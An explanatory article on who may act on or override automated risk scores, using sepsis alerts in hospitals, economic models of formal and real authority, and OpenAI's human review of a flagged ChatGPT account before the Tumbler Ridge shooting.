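# Who may act on an AI risk score, and when staff may override it

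## How an automated risk score comes to direct other people's work

An automated risk score is a number that software computes from data to estimate how likely an event is, such as a hospital patient developing sepsis within hours. Hospitals and public agencies attach instructions to these scores, so that when a score is high, a nurse draws blood, for example, or a critical-care team goes to the patient's bedside. Aviation and the process industries have long done much the same with cockpit and plant alarms. In all these settings, someone has to decide who sees the output, who must act on it and who may decline to.

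Much of the evidence comes from sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that doctors try to treat early. American hospitals have automated screening for it on a large scale. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025 some 731 hospitals were using the second version of a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records.

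### The Hart case

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes an incident "a few years ago", when Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department. An ambulance crew was reporting on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when a sepsis flag appeared in the hospital's electronic system. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told Hart to put the woman in a room, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined her and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. He warned that her kidneys could not clear a large volume of fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding volume.

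The story rests on Hart's own account, and versions of it differ. An earlier one, in Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), reports that the physician's intervention led to a slow infusion of fluids and does not mention dopamine. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) calls the alert "purportedly" AI-generated and lists the developer as unknown. The hospital would not discuss the case, though a spokesperson said that AI "supports, not supersedes, the expertise and judgment of our care teams". Nobody can know what the fluids would have done, so the case is better evidence of how an alert becomes an order than of harm averted.

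Neither account reports whether the woman had sepsis, and she may well have had it. Hart objected to the treatment tied to the flag, and that objection would have been equally sound even if the flag was correct.

### From the model to the patient

The process starts with a model, the software that turns a patient's record into a score. The model St. Rose used is unknown, but Epic's sepsis model shows how such systems work. It combines 66 features of the record and gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). A higher score means a higher risk, but the score is not a probability. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that a score of 60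 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

Before a risk score can direct anyone's work, the hospital must set a threshold, the score at which the system issues an alert. Epic recommended 25 as a starting point for evaluating its second model, and each health system then picks its own threshold.

The alert goes to a recipient, apparently the charge nurse in Hart's case, who consults a protocol that pairs the alert with an action. Sepsis protocols draw on published guidelines. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest at least 30 millilitres of intravenous fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours for patients whose sepsis has impaired their circulation. For someone weighing 70 kilograms, that is 2.1 litres. The guideline panel rated the certainty of the evidence as low and told clinicians to consider the individual patient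 when choosing the volume. That qualification covers circumstances such as a dialysis catheter. Neither account of the Hart case quotes the hospital's protocol, so it is unclear whether the qualification was missing from the protocol or was left out when the charge nurse turned it into a spoken order.

The chain ends with the person who acts, here Hart, and the patient. Hart was the first person in the chain to examine her.

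### What an alert is worth

Three measures describe how well a score performs at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition who do not trigger one. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, and it is the measure that matters most to the person who answers the alerts.

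Suppose a hospital scores 1,000 ward patients, 20 of whom have sepsis. At the chosen threshold, the score has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It therefore triggers alerts for 16 of the 20 patients with sepsis and misses 4. It also triggers alerts for 98 of the 980 patients without sepsis. Staff receive 114 alerts, of which 16 (14%) are true, so a nurse responding to these alerts will find no sepsis about six times out of seven.

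People who first see this result tend to suspect the arithmetic, since 80% and 90% sound like good scores for a test. But the healthy group is 49 times the size of the sick one, so even a small error rate among the healthy produces more false alerts than there are correct ones. The same imbalance makes the absence of an alert reliable, as only 4 of the 886 patients without one have sepsis.

The figures are invented but typical of real systems. Tuttle and colleagues ran Epic's second model on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals in the Boston area, with its output hidden from clinicians. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the hospitalisations. At a threshold of 25, the model had a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 87.6% and a positive predictive value of 14.5%. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of emergency-department systems,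 reports that most have 80–90% sensitivity and 70–90% specificity, and that some alerts have positive predictive values of 15–20%.

The example counts each patient once, which makes the alerts look more accurate. A system that rescores patients every 15 minutes can flag the same person repeatedly, and staff receive each alert separately. When Tuttle and colleagues judged individual predictions by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

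Positive predictive value also depends on how common sepsis is where the hospital uses the model. If 70 of the 1,000 patients have sepsis instead of 20, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the model produces 56 true alerts and 93 false ones, so 38% of alerts are true. In practice, sensitivity and specificity also vary between hospitals, so one hospital cannot safely rely on another's figures. Across the four American health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, sepsis occurred in between 2.2% and 7.1% of patients. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the lowest rate, yet 20% of its alerts were true, compared with 13% at the University of Michigan, where sepsis was more than twice as common but the model was worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

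Even the number of true sepsis cases depends on which definition is used. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital encounters. Of these, 2.9% met the definition usually used in research, and 1.2% met one based on the federal measure for hospital quality reporting.

### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more cases but produces more false alerts. The table applies three thresholds to the same 1,000 patients. The middle row is the example above, and the other two use plausible values chosen for illustration.

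| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Missed cases | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 90% | 80% | 18 | 196 | 2 | 8% |
| As in the example | 80% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 4 | 14% |
| Higher | 60% | 95% | 12 | 49 | 8 | 20% |

The averages in the last column don't show how sharply the number of false alerts per additional patient rises as the threshold drops. Moving from the higher threshold to the middle one finds four more patients but adds 49 false alerts, about 12 for each additional patient. Lowering the threshold again finds two more patients but adds another 98 false alerts, or 49 for each. If a bedside check takes ten minutes, this second change adds more than 16 hours of nursing time.

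Statistics can't settle whether two patients are worth 16 hours, and developers have answered the question differently. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems* found that many studies set the threshold to favour sensitivity. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an older emergency-department model whose developers started from the workload, aiming to identify 80% of sepsis patients with no more than 15 false alerts a day. Hospitals with the same aim can still need different thresholds. To catch 60% of cases, the four systems in the study by Wong and colleagues would have needed thresholds of 14, 29, 35 and 37 on nominally the same scale.

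The right threshold also depends on the action the protocol requires after an alert. If that action is a bedside check, the 98 false alerts take up staff time and attention, and may eventually cause alarm fatigue, in which staff respond more slowly or less often after many needless alerts. If the action is to give two litres of fluid, the same threshold exposes up to 98 people to treatment they may not need, which could harm some of them. A committee that approves a threshold for bedside checks has not approved it for automatic treatment, but the software does not distinguish between the two uses.

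### Who sees, who acts and who chose the threshold

A doctor who asks a colleague for advice can question the colleague and weigh the answer before deciding. The colleague knows what the advice is for, and the doctor is usually the one who acts on it. A risk score with a protocol attached commonly splits these roles among people who may never meet. At St. Rose, the charge nurse responded to the flag and Hart had to carry out the treatment. Whoever set the threshold did so earlier, for patients in general, and appears in neither account.

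Some hospitals separate the staff who send alerts from the staff who must respond to them. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that alerts come from a centralised monitoring team and that hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser says its tools support clinicians and leave decisions with care teams. Under such an arrangement, whoever sets the alert threshold can double the false alerts without doing any of the extra work, which falls to nurses who cannot change the threshold.

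Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, points out in the same article that models mostly analyse the electronic record, whereas clinicians also notice how a patient walks or answers a question. So the person with the most recent knowledge of the patient often has the least say over the settings. But bedside judgement can also be wrong, because a nurse sees one patient at a time and may miss a slow drift in laboratory values that software would pick up. Neither the score nor the nurse's judgement reflects all the relevant evidence, so somebody has to combine the two.

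Besides the threshold, many hospitals set a period during which alerts are muted after staff dismiss one. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute and found that the model was then hardly better than chance at separating patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not, probably because early false alerts caused later true ones to be muted. A bedside nurse who saw no alert could not tell whether one had been muted.

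Hospitals sometimes expect staff to respond to an alert without making clear what they are required to do. When UC Davis Health introduced a chest-worn sensor that flagged changes in vital signs, nurses asked how quickly they had to respond. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, says hospital leaders had few clear answers.

### How the alert arrives

Designers of clinical software have a rule of thumb, the "Five Rights", that every message should have the right content, recipient, format, channel and timing. The rule doesn't cover what recipients may do if they disagree with the message. But the form of delivery largely determines who has to respond. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) sorts hospital systems into five forms.

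The most common alert is a pop-up window that the user must acknowledge before continuing. It appears for whoever has the patient's record open, who may be in the middle of another task or caring for the patient only briefly. A dashboard displays scores without interrupting anyone, but a high score may go unseen unless the hospital assigns someone to monitor the dashboard.

A worklist shows a team the patients whose risk scores are above a threshold, often in order of risk. Amusa and colleagues cite one that ranks patients at risk of adverse drug events for hospital pharmacists. The score determines whose case comes up first, but the pharmacist judges what the case needs.

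An alert linked to an order set goes further towards treatment, because it opens a prepared bundle of tests and drugs. In one sepsis system, the clinician launches the bundle by ticking a verification box. This saves time when the bundle suits the patient. For a patient like the woman in Nevada, the clinician has to notice that one item is dangerous and remove it.

The fifth form is a page or message to a team. Some sepsis alerts let a nurse summon a resident doctor, a pharmacist and the charge nurse to the bedside together, and the Society of Critical Care Medicine suggests such a huddle after a positive screen. The huddle brings together the people who can examine the patient and those who can change the orders. At St. Rose, this happened only because a physician was within earshot. Amusa and colleagues warn that messaging a team requires explicit hand-off rules, since a task sent to several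 people at once may be done twice or not at all.

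## What decision rights a risk score creates

A decision right is recognised authority to make a given decision, such as dismissing an alert or ordering treatment. Installing a sepsis score creates several new decisions for the hospital, such as where to set the alert threshold and when to dismiss an alert. Someone will end up making each of them, even if the hospital has not named who should.

### Seven rights and their holders

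A family doctor who uses a calculator to estimate a patient's risk holds every right over the result. She sees it, decides whether to share it, and can stop using the calculator if she no longer trusts it. A hospital system usually divides these rights among several people. The table lists seven of the rights, with one plausible holder for each on a ward.

| Right | What the holder decides | Possible holder |
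|---|---|---|
| See the score | Whether to look at it, and when | Any clinician with access to the record |
| Filter it | Which alerts reach other people | A nurse on a remote monitoring team |
| Call people to act | Who comes to the bedside | The charge nurse |
| Order the action | Which treatment the patient gets | A physician |
| Refuse or stop the action | Whether the treatment goes ahead | The bedside nurse or a physician |
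| Set the threshold | How high a score triggers an alert | A committee of clinicians and managers |
| Switch the model off | Whether the hospital uses the score at all | The executive responsible for clinical software |

Filtering is the easiest right to overlook, because people later in the process don't know which alerts they haven't received. Someone who isn't on shift and never meets the patients can hold this right, for example by setting how long alerts stay muted after a dismissal.

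Refusing and stopping share a row, but only stopping prevents other staff from acting. Hart refused to give the fluids himself, but nothing in either account suggests that he could have prevented the charge nurse from asking a colleague to give them. It took a physician's order to settle the matter.

### Four things that "may" can mean

Naming who holds a right doesn't specify what kind of right it is. In 1913 the American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word "right" for four different relations, and he defined each by what it implies for someone else. His distinctions apply equally well to the rules of a hospital ward. Suppose a patient has triggered a sepsis alert and the protocol calls for fluids, but the patient's nurse thinks fluids would be dangerous.

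The nurse has a *liberty* (Hohfeld usually called it a "privilege") to ignore the alert if no duty requires acting on it. A liberty doesn't oblige other people not to interfere. In Hohfeld's example, the owners of a shrimp salad tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but they don't agree to stay out of his way. He wrongs nobody by eating it, but the owners may still hold on to the dish. Similarly, a charge nurse can excuse this nurse from acting on the alert and still send a colleague to start the fluids.

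A *power* to cancel the order would prevent that, because using a power changes what other people have to do. The colleague has a duty to give the fluids until the nurse cancels the order. Hohfeld distinguished a legal power from the physical ability to use it and from permission to use it. For example, the hospital's software may let the nurse click "cancel" even though the hospital treats such a cancellation as void. Or the cancellation may be valid, but the nurse may have broken a rule by not consulting the physician first.

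Someone has a *claim* to a physician's review only if some physician has a duty to provide one. If the policy lets nurses request a review but doesn't require anyone to come, the nurse has only a liberty to ask. Hart got his review by chance, because no physician had a duty to provide it.

An *immunity* from punishment means that managers lack the power to discipline the nurse for refusing. A hospital can grant this immunity without the liberty to refuse, or the liberty without the immunity. It might require nurses to follow the protocol but promise not to punish departures made in good faith. Or it might free nurses from any duty to follow alerts but keep the power to dismiss staff without giving a reason, so a nurse who broke no rule could still lose the job.

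Many policies state only that staff may use their judgement. That phrase most naturally grants the liberty, but the colleague still doesn't know whether the order stands, the physician whether to come, or the manager whether discipline is allowed. A charge nurse and a bedside nurse can also read it differently in good faith. The charge nurse may take it to cover how to carry out the protocol, while the bedside nurse takes it to cover whether to carry it out at all. The spokesperson's statement that AI at St. Rose supports staff judgement and does not supersede it has the same weakness, since both sides of the argument over the fluids could have cited it.

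The difference between a right to act and a duty to act causes similar trouble. Hohfeld pointed out that a person can have both at once. For example, a landowner who has promised someone by contract that he will enter his own land is both free and obliged to enter it. So a rule that nurses "have the authority" to call the rapid response team, the critical-care staff who come to a deteriorating ward patient, does not settle whether a nurse who sees an alert and doesn't call has done anything wrong. The nurse may choose not to call unless the rule also imposes a duty, in which case the hospital has committed itself to finding the staff time that duty requires. When the nurses at UC Davis asked how quickly they had to respond to the new sensor, they were asking what duty they had, and their managers had evidently not decided.

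### The physician who signs

A person can have the right to decide but decide very little in practice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. They start from the economist Herbert Simon's view that a worker accepts a boss's authority only within an "area of acceptance". Hart's refusal shows where such an area ends. But most of their paper concerns the opposite problem, in which the boss has the right to make the final decision but lets the subordinate make it.

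Their model has a boss and a subordinate who must choose one project from several. The projects look alike until somebody studies them, and some are so bad that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. Each can raise their own probability by working harder. Their interests overlap only in part, so the boss's favourite project earns her *B*, while the subordinate's favourite earns the boss a fraction of that, α*B*.

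An informed boss picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his proposal, because part of *B* is better than nothing. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, the boss can therefore expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

Suppose the boss learns the facts in 20% of cases and the subordinate in 80%. The boss's choice prevails 20% of the time and the subordinate's 64% of the time, and in the remaining 16% nobody knows enough to act. The paperwork would still show the boss's signature on every decision.

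The boss could regain control by checking more, but her subordinate would then put in less effort. His research benefits him when she knows nothing, so the more often she is informed, the less reason he has to investigate. If she gives him the formal right to decide, he investigates more, but she must accept choices she would not have made. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss with many subordinates tends to lose real authority because she has less attention for each case, and that urgency has the same effect because it leaves her less time to check.

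Both conditions hold for a physician who receives a sepsis alert with a prepared set of orders attached. The physician has formal authority because the orders don't take effect without a signature. When several alerts are waiting and a guideline urges early treatment, the model predicts that the physician will sign quickly and check little. Real authority then passes to the people who chose the threshold and wrote the order set, because their choices determine what the physician is given to sign.

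In one respect, the comparison makes the hospital's process look safer than it is. The boss in the model can safely sign because the subordinate has studied the options. The committee that wrote the order set has never examined this patient, and the record it relies on may not mention a dialysis catheter. If the physician signs without looking, the order may take effect without review by anyone who knows the relevant facts.

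A footnote in the paper suggests a partial remedy. If one of the options would do harm, an uninformed boss can still refuse to sign until the subordinate provides verifiable evidence that the proposal is not the harmful one. Similarly, a physician on a ward could sign for a large volume of fluid only after someone at the bedside has confirmed that the patient's heart and kidneys can cope with it. The physician can then make some use of the formal right to decide without examining every patient. The requirement also gives the nurse a reason to check the patient, which the nurse would lack if the physician were expected to sign regardless.

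The model also covers an arrangement in which the subordinate starts work without approval and the boss can reverse the decision later at some loss. Hospitals do much the same when a standing protocol lets nurses begin treatment before a physician reviews it. This works better when the action is easy to reverse, such as ordering a blood test, than when it is hard to reverse, such as giving two litres of fluid to a patient whose kidneys have failed.

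### Final say for the software or for the staff

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model by replacing the boss's own research with an AI. The AI finds the option the employer prefers with probability *E*, and the employer decides whether the AI or an employee gets the final say. If the AI has the final say, the employee's proposal counts only when the AI finds nothing. If the employee has it, the AI's recommendation is the fallback.

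Under both arrangements, the employee puts in less effort as the AI improves, and the least when the AI has the final say. The paper calls this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". The table uses the paper's equations with invented assumptions: the employee's preferred option is worth 90% of the ideal to the employer, the AI's choice is worth half as much to the employee as the employee's own, and the burden of effort rises with the square of the effort. "Effort" is the chance that the employee works out the answer, and "result" is the employer's average outcome as a share of the best possible.

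| How often the AI finds the best option | Effort if the AI decides | Result | Effort if the employee decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| 80% | 20% | 84% | 60% | 86% |
| 90% | 10% | 91% | 55% | 90% |

An AI that is right half the time leaves the employer worse off than having no AI, whoever makes the final decision, because the employee's effort falls by more than the AI makes up for. Letting the employee make the final decision limits the loss until the AI is very good. With these values, an employee working without AI never misses anything, which no ward could count on. With less capable staff, a mediocre AI would do less harm or might help.

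The base model also assumes that the AI either finds the best option or makes no recommendation, which is more favorable than a sepsis score whose alerts are mostly wrong. Athey and colleagues allow for mistakes in an extension. They find that an employer may benefit from choosing an AI whose recommendations the employee dislikes, because the employee will then work harder to avoid having to use them. They also find cases in which the employer should withhold a more reliable AI because it would reduce the employee's effort. A hospital would struggle to defend either policy to the family of a patient whose sepsis the better model would have caught.

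The paper's results depend on how much less staff check once the software is in place, and this applies to hospitals too. If their checking barely drops, improving the score helps and staff can keep the final say. If it drops sharply, a hospital that formally leaves the final say with nurses may get little independent judgement from them. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't measure how much checking drops.

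### A referral decision at OpenAI

The same rights also arise outside medicine. In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of a user who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to a letter from OpenAI's vice-president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports the same explanation from the company. According to the Canadian authorities, the user killed eight people in February 2026, six of them at a school, and then herself.

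OpenAI's detection system uses several kinds of software, including classifiers, and O'Leary refers to the thresholds of its automated systems. OpenAI has not described the system as a single risk score, but it is similar enough to one to test the list.

Only OpenAI's staff had the right to see the chats. British Columbia's attorney general said that even after the shooting, the company had refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI's reviewers also have the right to dismiss a flag, give it low priority or pass it on for deeper investigation, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

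Who had the right to call the police is in dispute. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that about a dozen employees debated the account and some urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. Lawsuits filed in September 2026 allege that the team responsible for public relations overruled the investigators. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, quotes a denial from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who says that the investigators and the legal department report to him. OpenAI's public description of its process does not name the person who can approve or veto a referral.

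If the Journal's sources are right, the employees who wanted to call the police were at liberty to argue for it but had no power to make the referral. Having read the chats did not give them real authority either. That is compatible with Aghion and Tirole's model, in which an informed boss overrules an informed subordinate, though nobody has established how much the leaders had read. The employees also disagreed among themselves, so the leaders were not rejecting a unanimous view.

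OpenAI could call the police but could not order them to act. Local officers had already visited the user's home several times over mental-health concerns and temporarily removed guns, according to The Wall Street Journal. No one can know whether a referral would have changed what they did next.

The right to set the threshold matters a great deal in this case, which involves two thresholds: the settings at which software flags an account, and the criteria people use to decide on a referral. OpenAI has since loosened the referral criteria, so that a user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account under the new criteria, so identical chats would now lead to the opposite decision. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that Canada's AI minister then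 asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline, so the figure can't show how far the new criteria changed its practice.

OpenAI's wording has also moved from a right towards a duty. In an earlier post, quoted by the Futurism reporter Al-Sibai, the company wrote that in cases of imminent threat "we may refer it to law enforcement". The April 2026 version reads "we notify law enforcement". OpenAI made this rule for itself and can still rewrite it. British Columbia is suing OpenAI for failing to warn the police, but the duty the province relies on has never been applied to an AI company, according to Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

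*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) proposes a law that would require online services to report clear threats. It says this law might not have settled the Tumbler Ridge case, where the threat was arguably unclear, and recommends that independent experts decide difficult cases. This would take the referral decision in those cases away from the company. But unless the law also covered filtering, the experts would see only the accounts that OpenAI's software had flagged and its reviewers had chosen to forward.

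## Who receives the alert: hospital deployments compared

Among hospitals that have published results from live risk scores, some sent the first alert to critical-care staff who had never met the patient, and others sent it to the nurse or physician already in charge of the patient. The first recipient can often decide not to pass an alert on, so a hospital's choice of recipient usually determines who filters the alerts for other staff.

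### Alerts that go to a specialist team

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, uses the shortest route. Its software texts the rapid response team directly when a patient scores 60 or more on the Epic Deterioration Index. The index, which is separate from Epic's sepsis model, runs from 0 to 100 and estimates the risk of decline from any cause. According to *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* in Becker's Hospital Review, a committee chose this route over alerting the bedside nurse or the attending physician (the doctor in charge of the patient's care) to avoid delays and extra administrative work.

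Each team that receives the alerts has a nurse and either a physician or an advanced practice provider, such as a nurse practitioner, according to *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, a news item from AONL, an association of nurse leaders. So the first people to learn of the risk normally include someone who can order treatment, and nobody on the ward can dismiss the alert before the team receives it.

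The results appeared in the journal NEJM AI in July 2026. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that among 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, deaths fell from 23.1% before the system to 18.6% afterwards. After adjustment for how sick the patients were, the odds of death fell by 18%. Team activations rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of high-risk stays, but transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly. Even with the texts, most high-risk stays had no activation, so someone was still deciding which flagged patients needed the team.

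The extra activations can't easily explain the whole fall in deaths. Out of every 100 high-risk stays, about 12 more had an activation and between four and five fewer ended in death. If the new activations had produced all the improvement, more than a third of them would have prevented a death, a remarkable rate for any hospital intervention. Earlier visits to patients the team would have seen anyway could account for some of the difference. The researchers also credit staff training and alerts in the electronic record. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, attributes the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm itself.

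Deaths may also have been falling already. In June 2024, AONL reported a 20% drop over two years and mentioned, along with the index, a new sepsis alert and a new process for reviewing deaths. But most of the hospitals got the index only in March 2024, so it can't have caused much of the drop.

Older studies of the same route disagree about whether it reduces deaths. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) compared two ward areas of a British hospital before and after software began relaying abnormal vital signs to the rapid response team. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) describes a randomised trial, published by Kollef and colleagues in 2014, in which patients whose alerts reached clinicians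 went home sooner than those whose alerts stayed hidden, but were no less likely to die or to need intensive care.

At Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in northern California, alerts go first to a nurse at a remote centre. Every hour, the Advance Alert Monitor estimates each ward patient's risk of dying or needing unplanned intensive care within 12 hours, and it issues an alert when the risk reaches 8%. The remote nurse reads the patient's record and contacts a rapid response nurse at the hospital, and the two review the case together. The hospital nurse then carries out a structured assessment and calls the patient's physician, who can start a rescue protocol, request an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both. The remote nurse can't order treatment, but afterwards follows the record to check that staff kept to the programme's standards.

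Ward staff do not see the score. In the pilot, at two hospitals, they could look it up on a dashboard. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) describes how Kaiser removed the displays when it expanded the programme, to prevent alert fatigue. Hiding the score also guards against what human-factors researchers call reliance, since a nurse who could see a low score might check that patient less often. This matters because, at Kaiser's threshold, the model catches only 49% of the patients who go on to deteriorate, and the rest score below it. But a ward nurse who never sees the score can't point out that it looks wrong.

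Escobar compared two groups of patients at 19 hospitals that joined the programme between August 2016 and January 2019. In 15,487 hospitalisations, an alert led to a response. In another 28,462, patients reached the same threshold before the programme had started at their hospital. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjustment, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (relative risk 0.84). Escobar estimates that the programme prevented 520 deaths a year, with a confidence interval from 209 to 831.

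This is better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, because the hospitals started at different times and the analysis could adjust for a general trend in survival. Among patients who never reached the threshold, the risk of death was nearly the same with the programme as without it (relative risk 0.97, with an interval that includes no difference). If the hospitals' care had been improving generally, these patients should have benefited too.

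It is harder to identify what the programme changed. Monitoring and treatment did not differ in any clinically significant way between the two groups. Patients in the programme were less likely to die without a palliative care referral, but a referral may only improve the experience of dying, not prevent death. Escobar therefore can't rule out a broad change in hospital culture as the explanation.

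Kaiser's design also needs a lot of staff. The 21 hospitals that now use it handle about 16,000 alerts a year, or roughly two per hospital per day. Each hospital keeps rapid response nurses on duty around the clock with no patients of their own, and all 21 share the cost of the remote centre. Escobar warns that many hospitals could not afford this. If Elven Mitchell's complaint about centralised alerts at Kaiser in Modesto is typical, bedside nurses still do some of the work.

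At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, rapid response nurses receive the alert but must persuade a physician to act on it. Duke's Sepsis Watch model estimates the risk of sepsis in emergency patients. A nurse monitors the results and phones the emergency physician, who decides whether to start treatment. Software then tracks the treatment until it is complete, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

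*Repairing Innovation*, by Elish and Watkins, gives the fullest account of what such an arrangement requires of staff, based on a two-year study at Duke. Physicians normally evaluate patients and give nurses instructions. Under Sepsis Watch, a nurse who was not caring for the patient had to call a physician and say what might be wrong, and the physician had the right to decide what to do. When physicians asked for the reason behind an alert, the nurses often couldn't give one. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," the nurse Dina Sarro says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*.

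The nurses made the arrangement work by learning how to make the calls. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes them drawing on their knowledge of the team's schedules, gauging physicians' moods by asking how they were, and adding their own clinical expertise. Elish and Watkins call this repair work, the labour of fitting a new technology into an organisation whose habits it has upset, and argue that it is often hidden and undervalued. A hospital that bought the same model but left the calls to whoever was free would have only part of what Duke used.

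Elish also wrote *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) with Sepsis Watch's developers, so she had unusual access but was not a complete outsider. Her fieldwork explains how staff made the calls succeed, but it does not measure whether patients did better. According to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024), nobody had reported patient outcomes for Sepsis Watch as of January 2024. In 2025, Valan and colleagues tested the model on 205,005 visits to four other emergency departments. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (Singla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model distinguished well between patients with and without sepsis, but this doesn't establish that a phone call about the result helps patients.

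### Alerts that go to the patient's own nurses and doctors

Stanford Hospital used the same Epic index as RWJBarnabas but alerted the patient's nurse and physician together, at a score of 65. The alert included instructions to hold a huddle, work through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps, but it required no particular treatment. Because both received the alert, neither could dismiss it for both of them without the other knowing.

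In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) used a method called regression discontinuity to evaluate the alert and the huddle without randomising anyone. A patient whose score peaks at 64 is about as sick as one whose score peaks at 66, but only the second patient's nurse and physician get an alert. A sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is therefore probably due to the alert and the huddle.

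Of 9,938 patients on four wards, 963 had a highest score within seven points of the alert threshold of 65. At the threshold, the alert reduced escalations (rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care or cardiac arrests) by 10.4 percentage points, with a wide confidence interval of 0.8 to 20.1 points. The result lost statistical significance when the analysis included patients more than nine points from the threshold. But the same comparison found no significant jump at 65 among patients who had no alerts. The estimate for deaths was 0.4 points lower, but the data were compatible with anything from 6.4 points lower to 5.6 points higher. The method also can't be used to estimate an alert's effect on patients far from the threshold, such as those with a score of 85.

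Stanford counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome, whereas RWJBarnabas's programme was meant to work partly by prompting more of these calls. A huddle may well solve a problem before anyone needs the rapid response team. But a physician already at the bedside also has less reason to call for help, so calls could fall even if patients were no better off.

The University of California San Diego gives the nurse more control. In its two emergency departments, a sepsis model called COMPOSER triggers an alert when a nurse opens the chart of a patient at risk. The nurse can answer that they don't suspect an infection, that treatment is already under way, or that they will notify the physician immediately. The first answer mutes the alert for eight hours, and the other two mute it for twelve. The physician, who orders any treatment, gets no alert unless the nurse passes it on.

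Boussina and colleagues chose nurses to receive the alert because they open charts more often than physicians. An emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients and can miss an alert that appears only in an open chart. Nurses said they would notify the physician in about 55% of cases and left about 6% of alerts unanswered. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month on average, so they had time to consider each one. An earlier system alerted frontline nurses using an automated version of a standard early warning score, but it produced so many alerts that the nurses largely ignored it.

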